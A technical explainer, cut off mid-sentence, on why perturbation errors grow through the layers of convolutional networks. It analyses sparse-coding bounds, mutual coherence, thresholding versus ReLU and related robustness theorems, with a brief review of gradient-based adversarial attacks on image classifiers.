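# Error Amplification Through the Layers of a Deep Network and the Role of Dictionary Coherence

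## Perturbations, sparse codes and mutual coherence

When a neural network's input is altered slightly, its activations (the numbers that the units in each layer output) can differ from those for the original input. Error amplification is the growth of this difference from one layer to the next. In a convolutional neural network, a common design for images, each layer slides small arrays of weights (filters) over its input, adds an offset (the bias) to each result and replaces negative values with zero. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a change that survives the first layer enters the second and can be large enough by the last layer to alter the network's answer.

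Practitioners measure this growth in error directly by comparing activations layer by layer. A mathematical account of it comes from signal processing. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) treats each layer as a procedure that estimates which few building blocks make up its input. The paper's error bounds grow with depth, and they grow faster when the building blocks resemble one another. It is harder to determine whether resemblance between filters also controls the growth in trained networks, because other properties of the layers, such as the size of their weights, could drive it.

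### Adversarial perturbations

A perturbation is a small change added to an input, and it is adversarial if someone has chosen it to cause a wrong output. In *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) write the attacked input as Y = X + E and require the norm of E to be at most a budget ε. Two norms are relevant here. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can differ greatly for large inputs: a change of 0.007 to each of 10,000 pixels has a max norm of 0.007 and a Euclidean norm of 0.7.

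*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial attacks mostly by the gap between the effects of worst-case and random perturbations. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs with weight vector w, a perturbation η adds wᵀη to the sum. Under a max-norm limit of ε, the sum increases most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 10,000 weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.007, the sum increases by 7. If each input moved by ε in a random direction instead, the sum would typically change by about 0.07.

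For a whole network the same recipe needs one more step. The loss J is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for the correct label y. Near a given input x, the loss is roughly linear in x, so its gradient can play the part of the weight vector:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it costs one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1 they used a far larger ε of 0.25, and one network then misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible. Their defence is that the digits are nearly pure black and white, and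 people still read them without trouble.

The direction of the perturbation causes the misclassifications. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, while the same kind of network trained on attacked images misclassified 17.9%.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method of taking one step along the gradient sign was designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. Kurakin and colleagues refined it by taking several smaller steps and clipping the result to the same ε, which gave stronger attacks. Projected gradient descent frames the same idea as constrained optimisation, repeatedly stepping uphill on the loss and returning to the nearest point within the limit ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial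 Attacks* (2017) uses it in adversarial training to search for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the training step then lowers the loss at that point.

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst error growth possible from perturbations up to a given size, since a better attack might cause more. The proofs give an upper bound. A large gap between the two bounds may come from a weak attack, a loose proof, or both.

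### Dictionaries and sparse codes

A dictionary is a matrix D whose columns, called atoms, combine to build a signal X. A sparse code Γ is a vector with few non-zero entries, which are the weights of the atoms used, so that X = DΓ. The positions of these entries are the support of Γ.

Three atoms in the plane are enough for an example. Let all three have length 1 and point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

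d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, √3/2).

The signal X = (1, √3) is twice d₂, so the code (0, 2, 0) produces it. Because d₂ is the sum of d₁ and d₃, the code (2, 0, 2) also produces the same signal. When there are more atoms than dimensions, each signal has infinitely many codes. Sparse coding selects the one with the fewest non-zeros, here (0, 2, 0), whose support is only the second position.

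### Mutual coherence

Whether the sparsest code is unique, and whether a simple method can find it, depends on how alike the atoms are. Mutual coherence measures this by the worst pair. For unit-length atoms it is the largest absolute inner product between two different ones:

μ(D) = max |dᵢᵀdⱼ| over all i ≠ j.

For the three atoms above, d₁ᵀd₂ = ½, d₁ᵀd₃ = −½ and d₂ᵀd₃ = −¼ + ¾ = ½, so μ = ½. In general, μ ranges from 0 for perpendicular atoms to 1 for duplicates. *Working Locally Thinking Globally* (Papyan, Sulam and Elad, 2017) starts from the classical result that a code is guaranteed to be the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zeros. With μ = ½ the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only codes that use a single atom.

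Similar atoms are hard to tell apart because a small change in the signal is enough to swap them. Suppose the signal is d₁ itself. Its inner product with d₁ is 1, and with a neighbouring atom at angle θ it is cos θ, which equals μ if these two are the closest pair. The shortest perturbation that makes both atoms match equally well moves the signal onto the line halfway between them. Its length is

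sin(θ/2) = √((1 − μ)/2).

When two atoms are 60 degrees apart, the perturbation needed to put the wrong atom in the code is 0.5, half the length of the signal. At 10 degrees, where μ is about 0.985, it is 0.087, less than a fifth as large.

Coherence cannot be made as low as one likes. Once there are more atoms than dimensions, some pair has to lean together, and the Welch bound says by how much at least. For m unit-length atoms in n dimensions, with m greater than n,

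μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

Strohmer and Heath sketch a short proof in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*. It uses the Gram matrix DᵀD, the m × m table of all inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to m. At most n of them are non-zero, so their squares sum to at least m²/n. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the table, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Therefore m²/n ≤ m + m(m − 1)μ², and solving for μ gives the bound.

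For m = 150 and n = 100, the bound is √(50/14,900), or about 0.058. Even a dictionary that reached this bound would guarantee uniqueness only for codes with at most nine non-zeros. For three atoms in the plane the bound is ½, which the example reaches. Equality requires every pair of atoms to have the same absolute inner product and D to be a tight frame, meaning that D times its transpose is a multiple of the identity. For some values of m and n, no dictionary meets both conditions. For five vectors in three dimensions, for example, the bound is 0.408, but the lowest possible coherence is 0.447.

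Because μ is a maximum, a single pair of near-duplicate filters among thousands puts it close to 1, even if the rest are well spread. It also does not measure how large a layer's filters are, since the atoms have unit length.

### Soft thresholding and the ReLU

The fastest way to estimate a sparse code is to take the inner product of the signal with every atom, DᵀX, and discard the weak responses. Soft thresholding sets responses between −β and β to zero and moves the rest towards zero by β. For the signal (1, √3) the three responses are 1, 2 and 1. With β = 1 the estimate is (0, 1, 0), which has the right support, but its nonzero entry should be 2. Hard thresholding removes the same weak responses but leaves the strong ones unchanged, so here it would return the true code, (0, 2, 0).

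The two unwanted responses of 1 are interference, and their size comes straight from coherence. In general the response of atom i is

dᵢᵀX = Γᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Γⱼ dᵢᵀdⱼ.

Suppose k atoms are active, with weights between Γmin and Γmax in absolute value. An active atom responds with at least Γmin − (k − 1)μΓmax, and an idle one with at most kμΓmax. A threshold that separates them certainly exists if

k < ½(1 + (1/μ) · Γmin/Γmax).

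This is the noiseless case of the condition under which Papyan and colleagues prove that thresholding finds the correct support. It is stricter than the uniqueness condition, and noise makes it stricter still, because interference from atoms with large coefficients can mask an atom with a small one.

If the code's entries must be non-negative, soft thresholding becomes max(z − β, 0). This is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), applied to z + b with bias b = −β. A neural network layer that computes ReLU(WᵀX + b) therefore performs one step of non-negative soft thresholding over the dictionary W.

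The match is not exact. A network has a separate bias for each filter, while the textbook method has one threshold. Papyan and colleagues rightly treat this difference as a detail, because thresholds can vary too. A positive bias fits less well because it amounts to a negative threshold, which raises weak responses instead of removing them.

Non-negative codes can express everything signed codes can if −D is appended to the dictionary D, because each negative weight becomes a positive weight on a negated atom. But the doubled dictionary contains each atom and its negative, so its mutual coherence μ is 1 and any guarantee stated in terms of μ is vacuous. Papyan and colleagues prove their stability theorem for the forward pass with the two-sided threshold, and they acknowledge that this describes a slightly different network, whose ReLU also lets strong negative responses through.

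### Local sparsity

In a convolutional dictionary, the atoms are shifted copies of a few filters. With m filters of length n and a signal of length N, there are Nm atoms, one for each filter at each position. Multiplying the signal by Dᵀ slides the filters along it and takes an inner product at each position. Coherence therefore also depends on the inner products between shifted copies of the same filter. A smooth filter overlaps heavily with a copy of itself shifted by one position; for the filter (1, 1, 1)/√3, the inner product is ⅔. Larger shifts reduce the overlap. Papyan and colleagues reached a coherence of 0.000244 with a wavelet filter of length 29 shifted six positions at a time, but that dictionary has only one atom for every six signal entries, so the Welch bound does not limit its coherence.

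With many filters, each copied at every position, the lowest possible coherence is about 1/√(2n). *Working Locally Thinking Globally* (2016), an earlier version of the 2017 paper, uses the example of n = 128, which gives a coherence of 1/16. The uniqueness condition then allows at most eight non-zeros in the whole code. The limit stays at eight even for a signal a million samples long, which makes the condition nearly useless.

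The way out is to count non-zeros by neighbourhood. Eight active atoms crowded into one spot make that spot hard to decode, because they all overlap. Eight atoms scattered along a long signal hardly touch one another, and each is easy to find. What matters is the most crowded place. Local sparsity is accordingly the largest number of non-zeros in any local window of the code. The window, known as a stripe, holds the weights of all atoms that overlap a given stretch of n samples, which makes (2n − 1)m entries. If γᵢ is the stripe at position i, the local sparsity is

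‖Γ‖₀,∞ = max over i of ‖γᵢ‖₀,

where ‖·‖₀ counts non-zero entries. In the 2017 paper Papyan and colleagues show that the old guarantee survives with this count in place of the total. In the example, eight non-zeros per stripe are now allowed, and the total may grow with the signal.

### Two layers, and the forward pass

The multi-layer convolutional sparse model applies the idea twice. The signal has a sparse code, and that code, treated as a signal in its own right, has a sparse code over a second dictionary:

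X = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂.

Both Γ₁ and Γ₂ must be locally sparse. If the atoms of D₁ are short edges, an atom of D₂ specifies how to combine a few of them, perhaps into a corner. Since X = D₁D₂Γ₂, the signal is also a sum of these larger pieces, which Papyan and colleagues call molecules. More layers follow the same pattern.

The double requirement is hard to meet because, with arbitrary dictionaries, a sparse Γ₂ generally yields a denser Γ₁, and the representations keep getting denser in layers closer to the signal. To make test signals that fit their own model, Papyan and colleagues had to design dictionaries whose deeper-layer filters had only seven non-zero entries out of twenty, with shifted copies six positions apart.

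Given X, layered thresholding estimates the codes in order. The first estimate comes from thresholding D₁ᵀX, and the second from thresholding D₂ᵀ times the first estimate. With the non-negative soft threshold, the two steps together are

Γ̂₂ = ReLU(D₂ᵀ ReLU(D₁ᵀX − β₁) − β₂).

A two-layer convolutional network computes

ReLU(W₂ᵀ ReLU(W₁ᵀX + b₁) + b₂).

The two expressions are identical when W₁ = D₁, W₂ = D₂, b₁ = −β₁ and b₂ = −β₂, so the forward pass, which computes a network's output from its input, is layered thresholding. Papyan and colleagues leave out pooling, the step in which many networks summarise neighbouring activations with a single value.

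The identity is arithmetic and holds for any weights whose biases can serve as thresholds. The error guarantees also require that photographs obey the model with a trained network's filters as the dictionaries, which the identity does not establish. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical assumptions do not hold in their tests on real images, where no true model is available.

The formula also shows why the error bounds grow with depth. The second step uses the estimate of Γ₁ rather than Γ₁ itself, so any error in the first layer acts as a perturbation on the second.

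### Absolute and relative layer error

The absolute error at a layer is the norm of the difference between two vectors. The relative layer error is the norm of the difference between the perturbed and clean activations, divided by the norm of the clean activations. The proofs bound the absolute error, while most measurements on trained networks are of the relative error.

In the three-atom example, the absolute and relative errors grow by very different amounts. Adding the perturbation (0.3, 0) to the signal (1, √3), which has length 2, gives an absolute error of 0.3 and a relative error of 0.15 at the input. The three responses become 1.3, 2.15 and 0.85. A ReLU with threshold 1 then returns (0.3, 1.15, 0), whereas the clean signal gave (0, 1, 0), so the first atom has falsely entered the support. The absolute error has risen by about 12%, to 0.335. The relative error is also 0.335, more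 than double its input value, largely because the threshold halved the clean activation.

Another weakness of absolute error for comparing layers is that it depends on how each layer is scaled. Multiplying one layer's filters and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's filters by ten doesn't change what a ReLU network computes, but it makes the absolute error in the first layer's output ten times larger, while the relative error stays the same. The theory avoids this problem by requiring every atom to have unit length, which trained filters need not have. Papyan and colleagues write that relative error matters more in practice, and they report their experiments as signal-to-noise ratios, which are relative errors on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 20 decibels is a relative error of 0.1, and 40 decibels is 0.01. The noisy signals in one of their tests averaged 68.53 decibels, a relative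 error of about 0.0004.

The two traditions also compare different things. Measurements compare the perturbed activations with the clean ones, while the theorems for layered thresholding bound the distance between the perturbed activations and the true code that generated the signal. That distance is not zero even for a clean input. In the example, the true code is (0, 2, 0). The clean estimate misses it by 1.0 and the perturbed estimate by 0.90, so the perturbation moves the estimate 0.335 away from the clean activations but slightly closer to the true code. Bounding both distances to the true code does bound the gap between the clean and perturbed activations, because the gap can be no larger than the sum of those distances. Here that sum is 1.9, more than five times the actual gap.

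## Why the guaranteed error grows through a feed-forward network

Layered thresholding misses the true code partly because of the perturbation and partly because the method is approximate. Papyan and colleagues first prove an error bound for an ideal solver, which makes no such approximation, and even that bound grows with depth.

### An ideal solver

Let a signal X have true codes Γ₁, Γ₂, …, and let a perturbation E with a Euclidean norm of at most e₀ turn it into Y. The ideal solver returns locally sparse codes. Its first code Γ̂₁ must reproduce Y to within e₀, so ‖Y − D₁Γ̂₁‖₂ ≤ e₀. Its second code must reproduce Γ̂₁ to within e₁, where e₁ is the bound on the first code's error, and deeper layers follow the same rule.

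The true code also reproduces Y to within e₀, because Y − D₁Γ₁ = E. Two signals that each lie within e₀ of Y are at most 2e₀ apart. With Δ = Γ̂₁ − Γ₁, this means

‖D₁Δ‖₂² ≤ 4e₀²,

which is the source of the 4 in the theorem.

It remains to get from D₁Δ back to Δ. Let s be the local sparsity of both codes. Their difference has at most 2s non-zeros in a stripe, so each active atom overlaps at most 2s − 1 others. Multiplying out gives

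‖D₁Δ‖₂² = Σᵢ Δᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ΔᵢΔⱼ dᵢᵀdⱼ ≥ (1 − (2s − 1)μ) ‖Δ‖₂²,

because no inner product exceeds μ and |ΔᵢΔⱼ| is at most (Δᵢ² + Δⱼ²)/2. When atoms are alike, their contributions can partly cancel, so a large error in the code may leave only a small trace in the signal. Combining the two inequalities, and then treating Γ̂₁ as the perturbed signal for the second layer, gives the recursion

eᵢ² = 4eᵢ₋₁² / (1 − (2s − 1)μ).

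For s = 4, the error bound grows by a factor of 2 per layer at μ = 0, about 2.5 at μ = 0.05 and about 3.7 at μ = 0.1. Over five layers, it grows by factors of 32, 94 and 649. At μ = 1/7 the denominator reaches zero, and two different codes with four non-zeros per stripe might then produce the same signal.

The factor of 2 that remains at μ = 0 comes from the tolerance. The solver can return a code on the far side of Y from the true one, at distance 2e₀. The next layer's tolerance then has to be 2e₀, so the error can double again. In Romano and colleagues' version of the problem, only the first layer may miss its target, and every deeper code must reproduce the one above it exactly. Then Γ̂₁ − Γ₁ equals D₂(Γ̂₂ − Γ₂), and the same algebra gives the factor of 4 only once. The bound at μ = 0 stays at 2e₀ however deep the model is, and at μ = 0.05 each further layer multiplies it by 1.24 instead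 of 2.5. So a good part of the growth in the original theorem comes from allowing a mismatch at every layer.

An error in the code matters to a user only if it changes the label. Romano and colleagues take a single layer and two classes, with a linear classifier that computes the score wᵀΓ + ω and reads the class from its sign. Let O be the smallest distance of any clean signal's score from zero, on the correct side. An error Δ in the code changes the score by at most ‖w‖₂‖Δ‖₂, so the label is safe if

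2‖w‖₂e₀ / √(1 − (2s − 1)μ) < O.

Solved for the sparsity, this is their Theorem 7:

s < ½(1 + (1/μ)[1 − (2‖w‖₂e₀/O)²]).

With s = 4 and O/‖w‖₂ = 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes the label at μ = 0. This limit falls to 0.40 at μ = 0.05 and 0.27 at μ = 0.1. Romano and colleagues recommend a small ‖w‖₂ based on this result. A smaller norm helps only if the margin does not shrink along with it, since O/‖w‖₂ is the distance from the code to the decision boundary.

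The label can be right even when the solver picks some wrong atoms, because the argument depends only on the length of Δ. With more than two classes, the largest distance between any two classifiers' weight vectors replaces ‖w‖₂. Adding classes can increase that distance but never reduce it, which fits the observation that classifiers with many classes are easier to fool.

### The forward pass

A feed-forward network filters once and thresholds once per layer, without searching for codes that fit. Papyan and colleagues bound the resulting error patch by patch, where a patch is the stretch of a signal or code that one filter of the next layer covers. Let ε₀ be the largest Euclidean norm of the perturbation in any patch of the input, and let εᵢ be the bound on the largest Euclidean norm of the error in any patch of the i-th code.

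Perturbing the signal adds one term to the response of an atom:

dᵢᵀY = Γᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Γⱼ dᵢᵀdⱼ + dᵢᵀE.

The added term is at most ε₀ in size, because the atom has unit length and touches only one patch. With a local sparsity of s, an active atom therefore responds with at least Γmin − (s − 1)μΓmax − ε₀, and an idle atom with at most sμΓmax + ε₀. The threshold must fall between these values. In layer i, where the incoming error is εᵢ₋₁, the permitted range is

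sμΓmax + εᵢ₋₁ < βᵢ < Γmin − (s − 1)μΓmax − εᵢ₋₁.

Some threshold satisfies this only if the lower limit is below the upper one, which means

(2s − 1)μΓmax + 2εᵢ₋₁ < Γmin.

Layered thresholding finds exactly the right support in layer i if the sparsity s satisfies the theorem's condition, s < ½(1 + (1/μ) · Γmin/Γmax) − (1/μ) · εᵢ₋₁/Γmax.

The values on the support are still wrong. Interference shifts each one by up to (s − 1)μΓmax, the incoming error shifts it by up to εᵢ₋₁, and soft thresholding then moves it towards zero by βᵢ. If a patch holds at most p non-zeros, the Euclidean norm of its error is at most √p times the largest error in a single entry. Hence

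εᵢ = √p (εᵢ₋₁ + (s − 1)μΓmax + βᵢ).

Coherence enters this result through the interference term, through the lower limit on βᵢ, and through the condition that a valid threshold exists. The first two add to the error even when the input carries no perturbation at all. At the lowest permitted threshold the recursion becomes

εᵢ = √p (2εᵢ₋₁ + (2s − 1)μΓmax),

so with ε₀ = 0 the first layer already has an error bound of √p(2s − 1)μΓmax.

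Suppose p = s = 4 in every layer, all non-zeros equal 1, and ε₀ = 0.01. With the lowest threshold, each layer turns an error bound of ε into 4ε + 14μ. At μ = 0, the bounds after the first three layers are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64. The permitted range for the threshold narrows from 0.01–0.99 in the first layer to 0.16–0.84 in the third. In the fourth layer, the threshold would have to be both above 0.64 and below 0.36, which is impossible, so the guarantee covers only the first three layers.

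Hard thresholding has the same recursion without the βᵢ. Its bounds therefore grow more slowly:

| Coherence | Bounds with soft thresholding | Layers covered | Bounds with hard thresholding | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.64 | 3 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.18, 0.86 | 2 | 0.08, 0.22, 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.32, 0.94 | 2 |

A patch with four entries of 1 has a norm of 2, so a bound of 0.86 allows a relative error of 43%. Coherence makes the bound grow faster, but even with zero coherence (μ = 0), the soft-thresholding bound quadruples with each layer.

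The table also shows that the perturbation may account for little of the bound. If ε₀ is 0 instead of 0.01, the soft-thresholding bounds at μ = 0.01 are 0.14 and 0.70, and the guarantee still ends after two layers. Most of the 0.86 bound therefore comes from error that the method would make on a clean signal.

Papyan and colleagues ask why practitioners use the ReLU, a soft threshold, when hard thresholding has better guarantees. They tentatively suggest that hard thresholding is discontinuous at the threshold, which could make the filters harder to train. Both kinds of thresholding depend on Γmin/Γmax, a weakness that layered basis pursuit removes.

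### From the last layer's error to the label

Romano and colleagues extend the result for the forward pass to classification in their Theorem 12. The classifier reads the whole of the last code, so the count that matters is its total number of non-zeros, N, and not the number in one patch. The per-entry error in the last layer K is at most εK₋₁ + (s − 1)μΓmax + βK. Since the support is right, the error vector has at most N non-zeros. The label is therefore safe if the conditions for recovering the supports hold in every layer and

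O > ‖w‖₂ √N (εK₋₁ + (s − 1)μΓmax + βK).

In the example with μ = 0, the per-entry error after three layers is at most 0.32. If the last code has 100 non-zeros, its length is 10, and it must lie at least 3.2 from the decision boundary to guarantee a correct label. At μ = 0.01, the required distance is 4.3 after two layers. Recovering every support exactly therefore does not guarantee a correct label, and the ideal solver can give a correct label even with the wrong support.

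Romano and colleagues comment that, unless regularisation keeps the coherence small, the layers can easily amplify the noise, which they say practitioners call the error amplification effect. They cite Parseval networks, which train filters towards a tight frame, as a practical counterpart of such regularisation.

### Growth of the bound and growth of the error

An upper bound can grow even when the error doesn't. In the example at μ = 0, the bound quadruples for two reasons, neither of which is a property of the perturbation. One factor of 2 is √p. The proof bounds the largest error in any single entry, then multiplies by √p as if every entry in the patch could have that error at once. This can't happen with perpendicular atoms, because the squared inner products of a perturbation with perpendicular unit vectors sum to at most its squared length. Papyan and colleagues themselves suspect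 this step, and expect that an analysis that didn't first bound single entries might give smaller errors.

The other factor of 2 comes from the threshold, which must exceed the largest response that the incoming error could cause in an inactive atom. Soft thresholding then shrinks every surviving entry by the full threshold, even if the incoming error was smaller.

A more basic problem with reading the theorem as an account of error amplification is that it bounds the distance to the true codes, not the gap between clean and perturbed activations. Papyan and colleagues chose this deliberately. They regard a bound on the gap as trivial because a network alternates linear steps with ones that never push two values further apart. Romano and colleagues apply the practitioners' term to the growth of εᵢ and so equate two quantities that can behave very differently.

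The conditions of the theorem imply a much smaller bound on the difference between clean and perturbed activations. If they hold for every perturbation up to ε₀, they also hold when the perturbation is zero, so the network recovers the same, correct support for both inputs. On that support, the threshold subtracts the same amount from both sets of responses, and the interference from the clean signal is also the same. Both terms cancel in the difference, leaving DₐᵀE, where E is the perturbation and Dₐ contains only the active atoms.

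The most that Dₐᵀ can stretch a perturbation is its largest singular value. Each active atom overlaps at most s − 1 other active ones, so multiplying out as before, this time for an upper limit, shows that the singular value is at most

√(1 + (s − 1)μ).

The same argument applies to the next layer, with the difference between the first layer's clean and perturbed activations in place of E. For s = 4, this difference, measured over the whole code, grows by at most 7% per layer at μ = 0.05 and 14% at μ = 0.1, and does not grow at μ = 0. In the example with μ = 0.01, the bound on the distance from the true code reaches 0.86 after two layers, while the difference between clean and perturbed activations has grown by at most 3%.

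This bound holds only while the supports stay fixed. If a perturbation switches units on or off, the general limit on amplification is the spectral norm of the whole dictionary, which is its largest singular value. A layer with 64 unit-norm filters at every position of a single-channel image has 64 atoms per pixel, so its squared singular values average 64 and its spectral norm is at least 8, compared with 1.07 for fixed supports. If a trained network greatly enlarges the absolute difference between clean and perturbed activations, it is operating outside the theorem's conditions. The supports may be changing, the filters may have norms greater than one, or the images may not fit the sparse model.

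### Measured errors on artificial signals

Papyan and colleagues also measured the errors on their artificial test signals. They drew a third-layer code of length 100 with between 20 and 66 non-zeros, each +1 or −1, and multiplied it by three dictionaries in turn to get a signal of 21,600 samples. The first dictionary was the low-coherence wavelet dictionary, and the other two had a coherence of 0.00433. They added no noise and set the thresholds according to the theorems.

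Both versions of layered thresholding found every support, as guaranteed. The actual error relative to the true code was smallest in the first layer and largest in the last, although with hard thresholding it was about the same in the second and third layers. The input had no perturbation, so the method itself caused all of this growth.

Papyan and colleagues call the result potentially troubling for convolutional networks, but suggest that a trained network could avoid the problem because it learns its biases and need not use the thresholds from the theory. They reran soft thresholding with the smallest threshold that kept the correct number of non-zeros, which requires knowing the answer in advance. The error then grew more slowly with depth but was still larger than with hard thresholding.

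Papyan and colleagues added very weak noise in a five-layer test, and layered thresholding failed to find the supports. The non-zeros of the first-layer code differed too much in size, so the condition on Γmin/Γmax was not met. Coherence contributed little to the failure, since the dictionaries followed the same low-coherence design. Papyan and colleagues suspect that the normalisation steps in modern networks, which rescale activations, are related to this problem, but they do not analyse those steps. They also acknowledge that the ratio may matter less in practice than in a worst-case proof.

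Romano and colleagues tested how tight the classification bound is for a single layer, using random dictionaries, four non-zeros between 1 and 2, a unit-length classifier and a margin of 1. With 40 atoms in 100 dimensions, the bound was valid but loose, which they attribute to its worst-case assumptions. With 150 atoms, it fell to zero, so it gave no guarantee for any perturbation. For a signal whose largest entry is 2, no other dictionary of that size would have given a positive bound. With the test's values, the permitted perturbation is 0.25 − 7μ, which is positive only if the coherence μ is below 0.036, but the Welch bound shows that 150 atoms in 100 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.058.

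### Random perturbations and random signs

Directly after proving the bound for the ideal solver, Papyan and colleagues ask whether deep networks behave this way. They suspect the growth may come from their choice to treat the perturbation as adversarial. They write that an analysis with random noise might show better-controlled errors, and they leave it for later.

In the first layer, random noise would cause less error than the proof allows, since dᵢᵀE can be as large as ε₀ in the worst case, but random noise of length ε₀, spread over a patch of n entries, typically produces a response of only about ε₀/√n. This advantage may not carry over to the second layer, because the error that reaches it includes interference and threshold shifts, which depend on the signal and are not random. Random noise also wouldn't reduce the interference term, which depends on coherence.

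Murray and Tanner (2018), in *Towards an understanding of CNNs*, aim to reduce that interference term. They consider the worst-case assumptions pessimistic because the interference reaches sμΓmax only if every overlapping atom has the maximum inner product μ and all the contributions have the same sign. If the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel, and their sum is typically nearer to √s μΓmax. To get this cancellation, they change the model by multiplying each atom by an independent random sign, +1 or −1. They also replace the fixed threshold with a rule that keeps the k largest responses, which requires knowing how many non-zeros each code has.

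The proof, which Murray and Tanner give in full in *Deep CNN Sparse Coding Analysis*, uses a standard inequality for sums of random signs. For fixed numbers αᵢ and random signs σᵢ, the chance that |Σ σᵢαᵢ| exceeds t is at most 2 exp(−t²/(2Σαᵢ²)). Here the αᵢ are the interference terms and the incoming error, whose squares sum to at most Γmax²μ²s + ε². An idle atom can displace an active one only if interference and error push some response across the halfway mark Γmin/2. For one atom, the chance of this is at most

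2 exp(−Γmin² / (8(Γmax²μ²s + ε²))).

Adding up the probability of error over all atoms, layers and signals bounds the chance that any support is wrong. For a fixed chance of failure, the permitted number of non-zeros now grows as 1/μ² instead of 1/μ.

That is a large improvement for very small μ, but the constants matter. Take a single layer with 100,000 atoms, equal non-zeros, no noise and an accepted failure chance of 1%:

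| Coherence | Non-zeros per stripe, worst case | Non-zeros per stripe, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 74 |
| 0.001 | 500 | about 7,400 |

The probabilistic guarantee is better than the worst-case one only when the coherence is below about 0.015. Murray and Tanner note that image filters typically have at most 7 × 7 entries, with about twice as many filters as entries. For 98 filters of length 49, the coherence is at least 0.10, by the Welch bound, so the older, worst-case condition is better. Filters in deeper layers extend across all the channels of the layer below, so they are longer and can be less coherent.

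Assuming random signs does not reduce the error bound once the support is correct. Murray and Tanner take this part of their theorem from the worst-case analysis and use the recursion for hard thresholding, √p(εᵢ₋₁ + (s − 1)μΓmax), so the bound grows with depth exactly as before. Random signs do make correct supports more likely, which matters because the smaller bound on the difference between clean and perturbed activations requires correct supports.

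What the result means for trained networks is less clear, because their weights have no random signs. Murray and Tanner describe the signs as mainly a device for the proof, though they see a loose likeness to dropout, a training method that ignores a random set of units in each batch. The proof also assumes that the signs are independent of the perturbation, but an attacker who knows the weights could align the perturbation with a particular atom. The bound would then have to allow for the perturbation's full length in that atom's response. Murray and Tanner suggest that if good sparse coding helps explain why some networks work, encouraging low coherence during training should improve them.

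### Networks with random weights

Another way to study average behaviour is to make the filters themselves random. Papyan and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Giryes and colleagues that deep networks with independent random weights preserve the metric structure of their input data, which allows stable recovery of the data from the network's features. By this result, a small difference between two inputs neither explodes nor vanishes with depth in such networks.

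In a single layer with n inputs and m random filters of length 1, followed by a ReLU with no threshold, each filter picks up, on average, 1/n of the squared length of a small perturbation, and about half of the m units are active. The layer therefore multiplies the squared length of the perturbation by about m/(2n). The length stays about the same when there are twice as many filters as inputs, grows when there are more, and shrinks when there are fewer. If the filters have length c, the factor is c²m/(2n), so growth also depends directly on the size of the weights.

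Coherence does not appear in this factor. A set of 200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions typically has a coherence of about 0.4, at which the uniqueness condition allows only one non-zero per stripe. With 20,000 vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the coherence falls to about 0.06. In both cases m/(2n) is 1, so a typical perturbation keeps its length. The worst-case perturbation also grows by about the same amount at both sizes, because the largest singular value of such a matrix is close to 1 + √(m/n), or 2.4. For random filters, then, growth can be predicted from the number and length of the filters but not from their coherence. This may not hold for trained filters, which are not independent random draws.

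With no threshold, the relative error stays constant from layer to layer, because the clean activations and the perturbation change in length by the same factor. A positive threshold shrinks the clean activations more than the perturbation, so the relative error grows. If the threshold leaves only a tenth of the units active and m = 2n, a small perturbation shrinks to about 0.45 of its length, while the clean activations shrink to about 0.28 of theirs. The relative error then rises by a factor of 1.6 in that layer and by about ten over five such layers, even though the absolute error falls in each one.

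## Sparse coding methods with other error bounds

A single thresholding step makes errors even on a clean signal, because the active atoms interfere with one another. Other methods estimate the codes more carefully, and their error bounds grow at different rates and depend on coherence in different ways.

### Layered basis pursuit

Basis pursuit looks for the code Γ that minimises

ξ‖Γ‖₁ + ½‖Y − DΓ‖₂²,

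where ‖Γ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries and ξ sets how heavily the method penalises them. Layered basis pursuit solves this problem for the first dictionary, then treats the resulting code as the signal for the second, and so on.

A network can approximate the solution by repeating the thresholding step. After the usual filtering and thresholding, each repetition subtracts the current code's reconstruction from the input, filters the remainder, adds the result to the code and thresholds again. Romano and colleagues point out that with no repetitions this is the ordinary forward pass. The repetitions add feedback loops and computing time but no new weights. They also reduce interference, because they subtract most of the contribution of atoms already in the code before the other atoms respond again.

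In the earlier example with three atoms 60 degrees apart, the codes (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2) both produce the signal (1, √3). The absolute values of their entries sum to 2 and 4, so the first has the lower basis pursuit objective. With ξ = 0.1, basis pursuit returns (0, 1.9, 0), which is much closer to the true code than the (0, 1, 0) from thresholding.

In Romano and colleagues' Theorem 13, the local sparsity s in every layer must satisfy

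s ≤ ⅓(1 + 1/μ),

and the penalty in layer i must be ξᵢ = 4εᵢ₋₁, where εᵢ₋₁ bounds the error arriving from the layer before. The method then picks no wrong atoms, although it may miss some right ones, and with at most p non-zeros in a patch the error bound is

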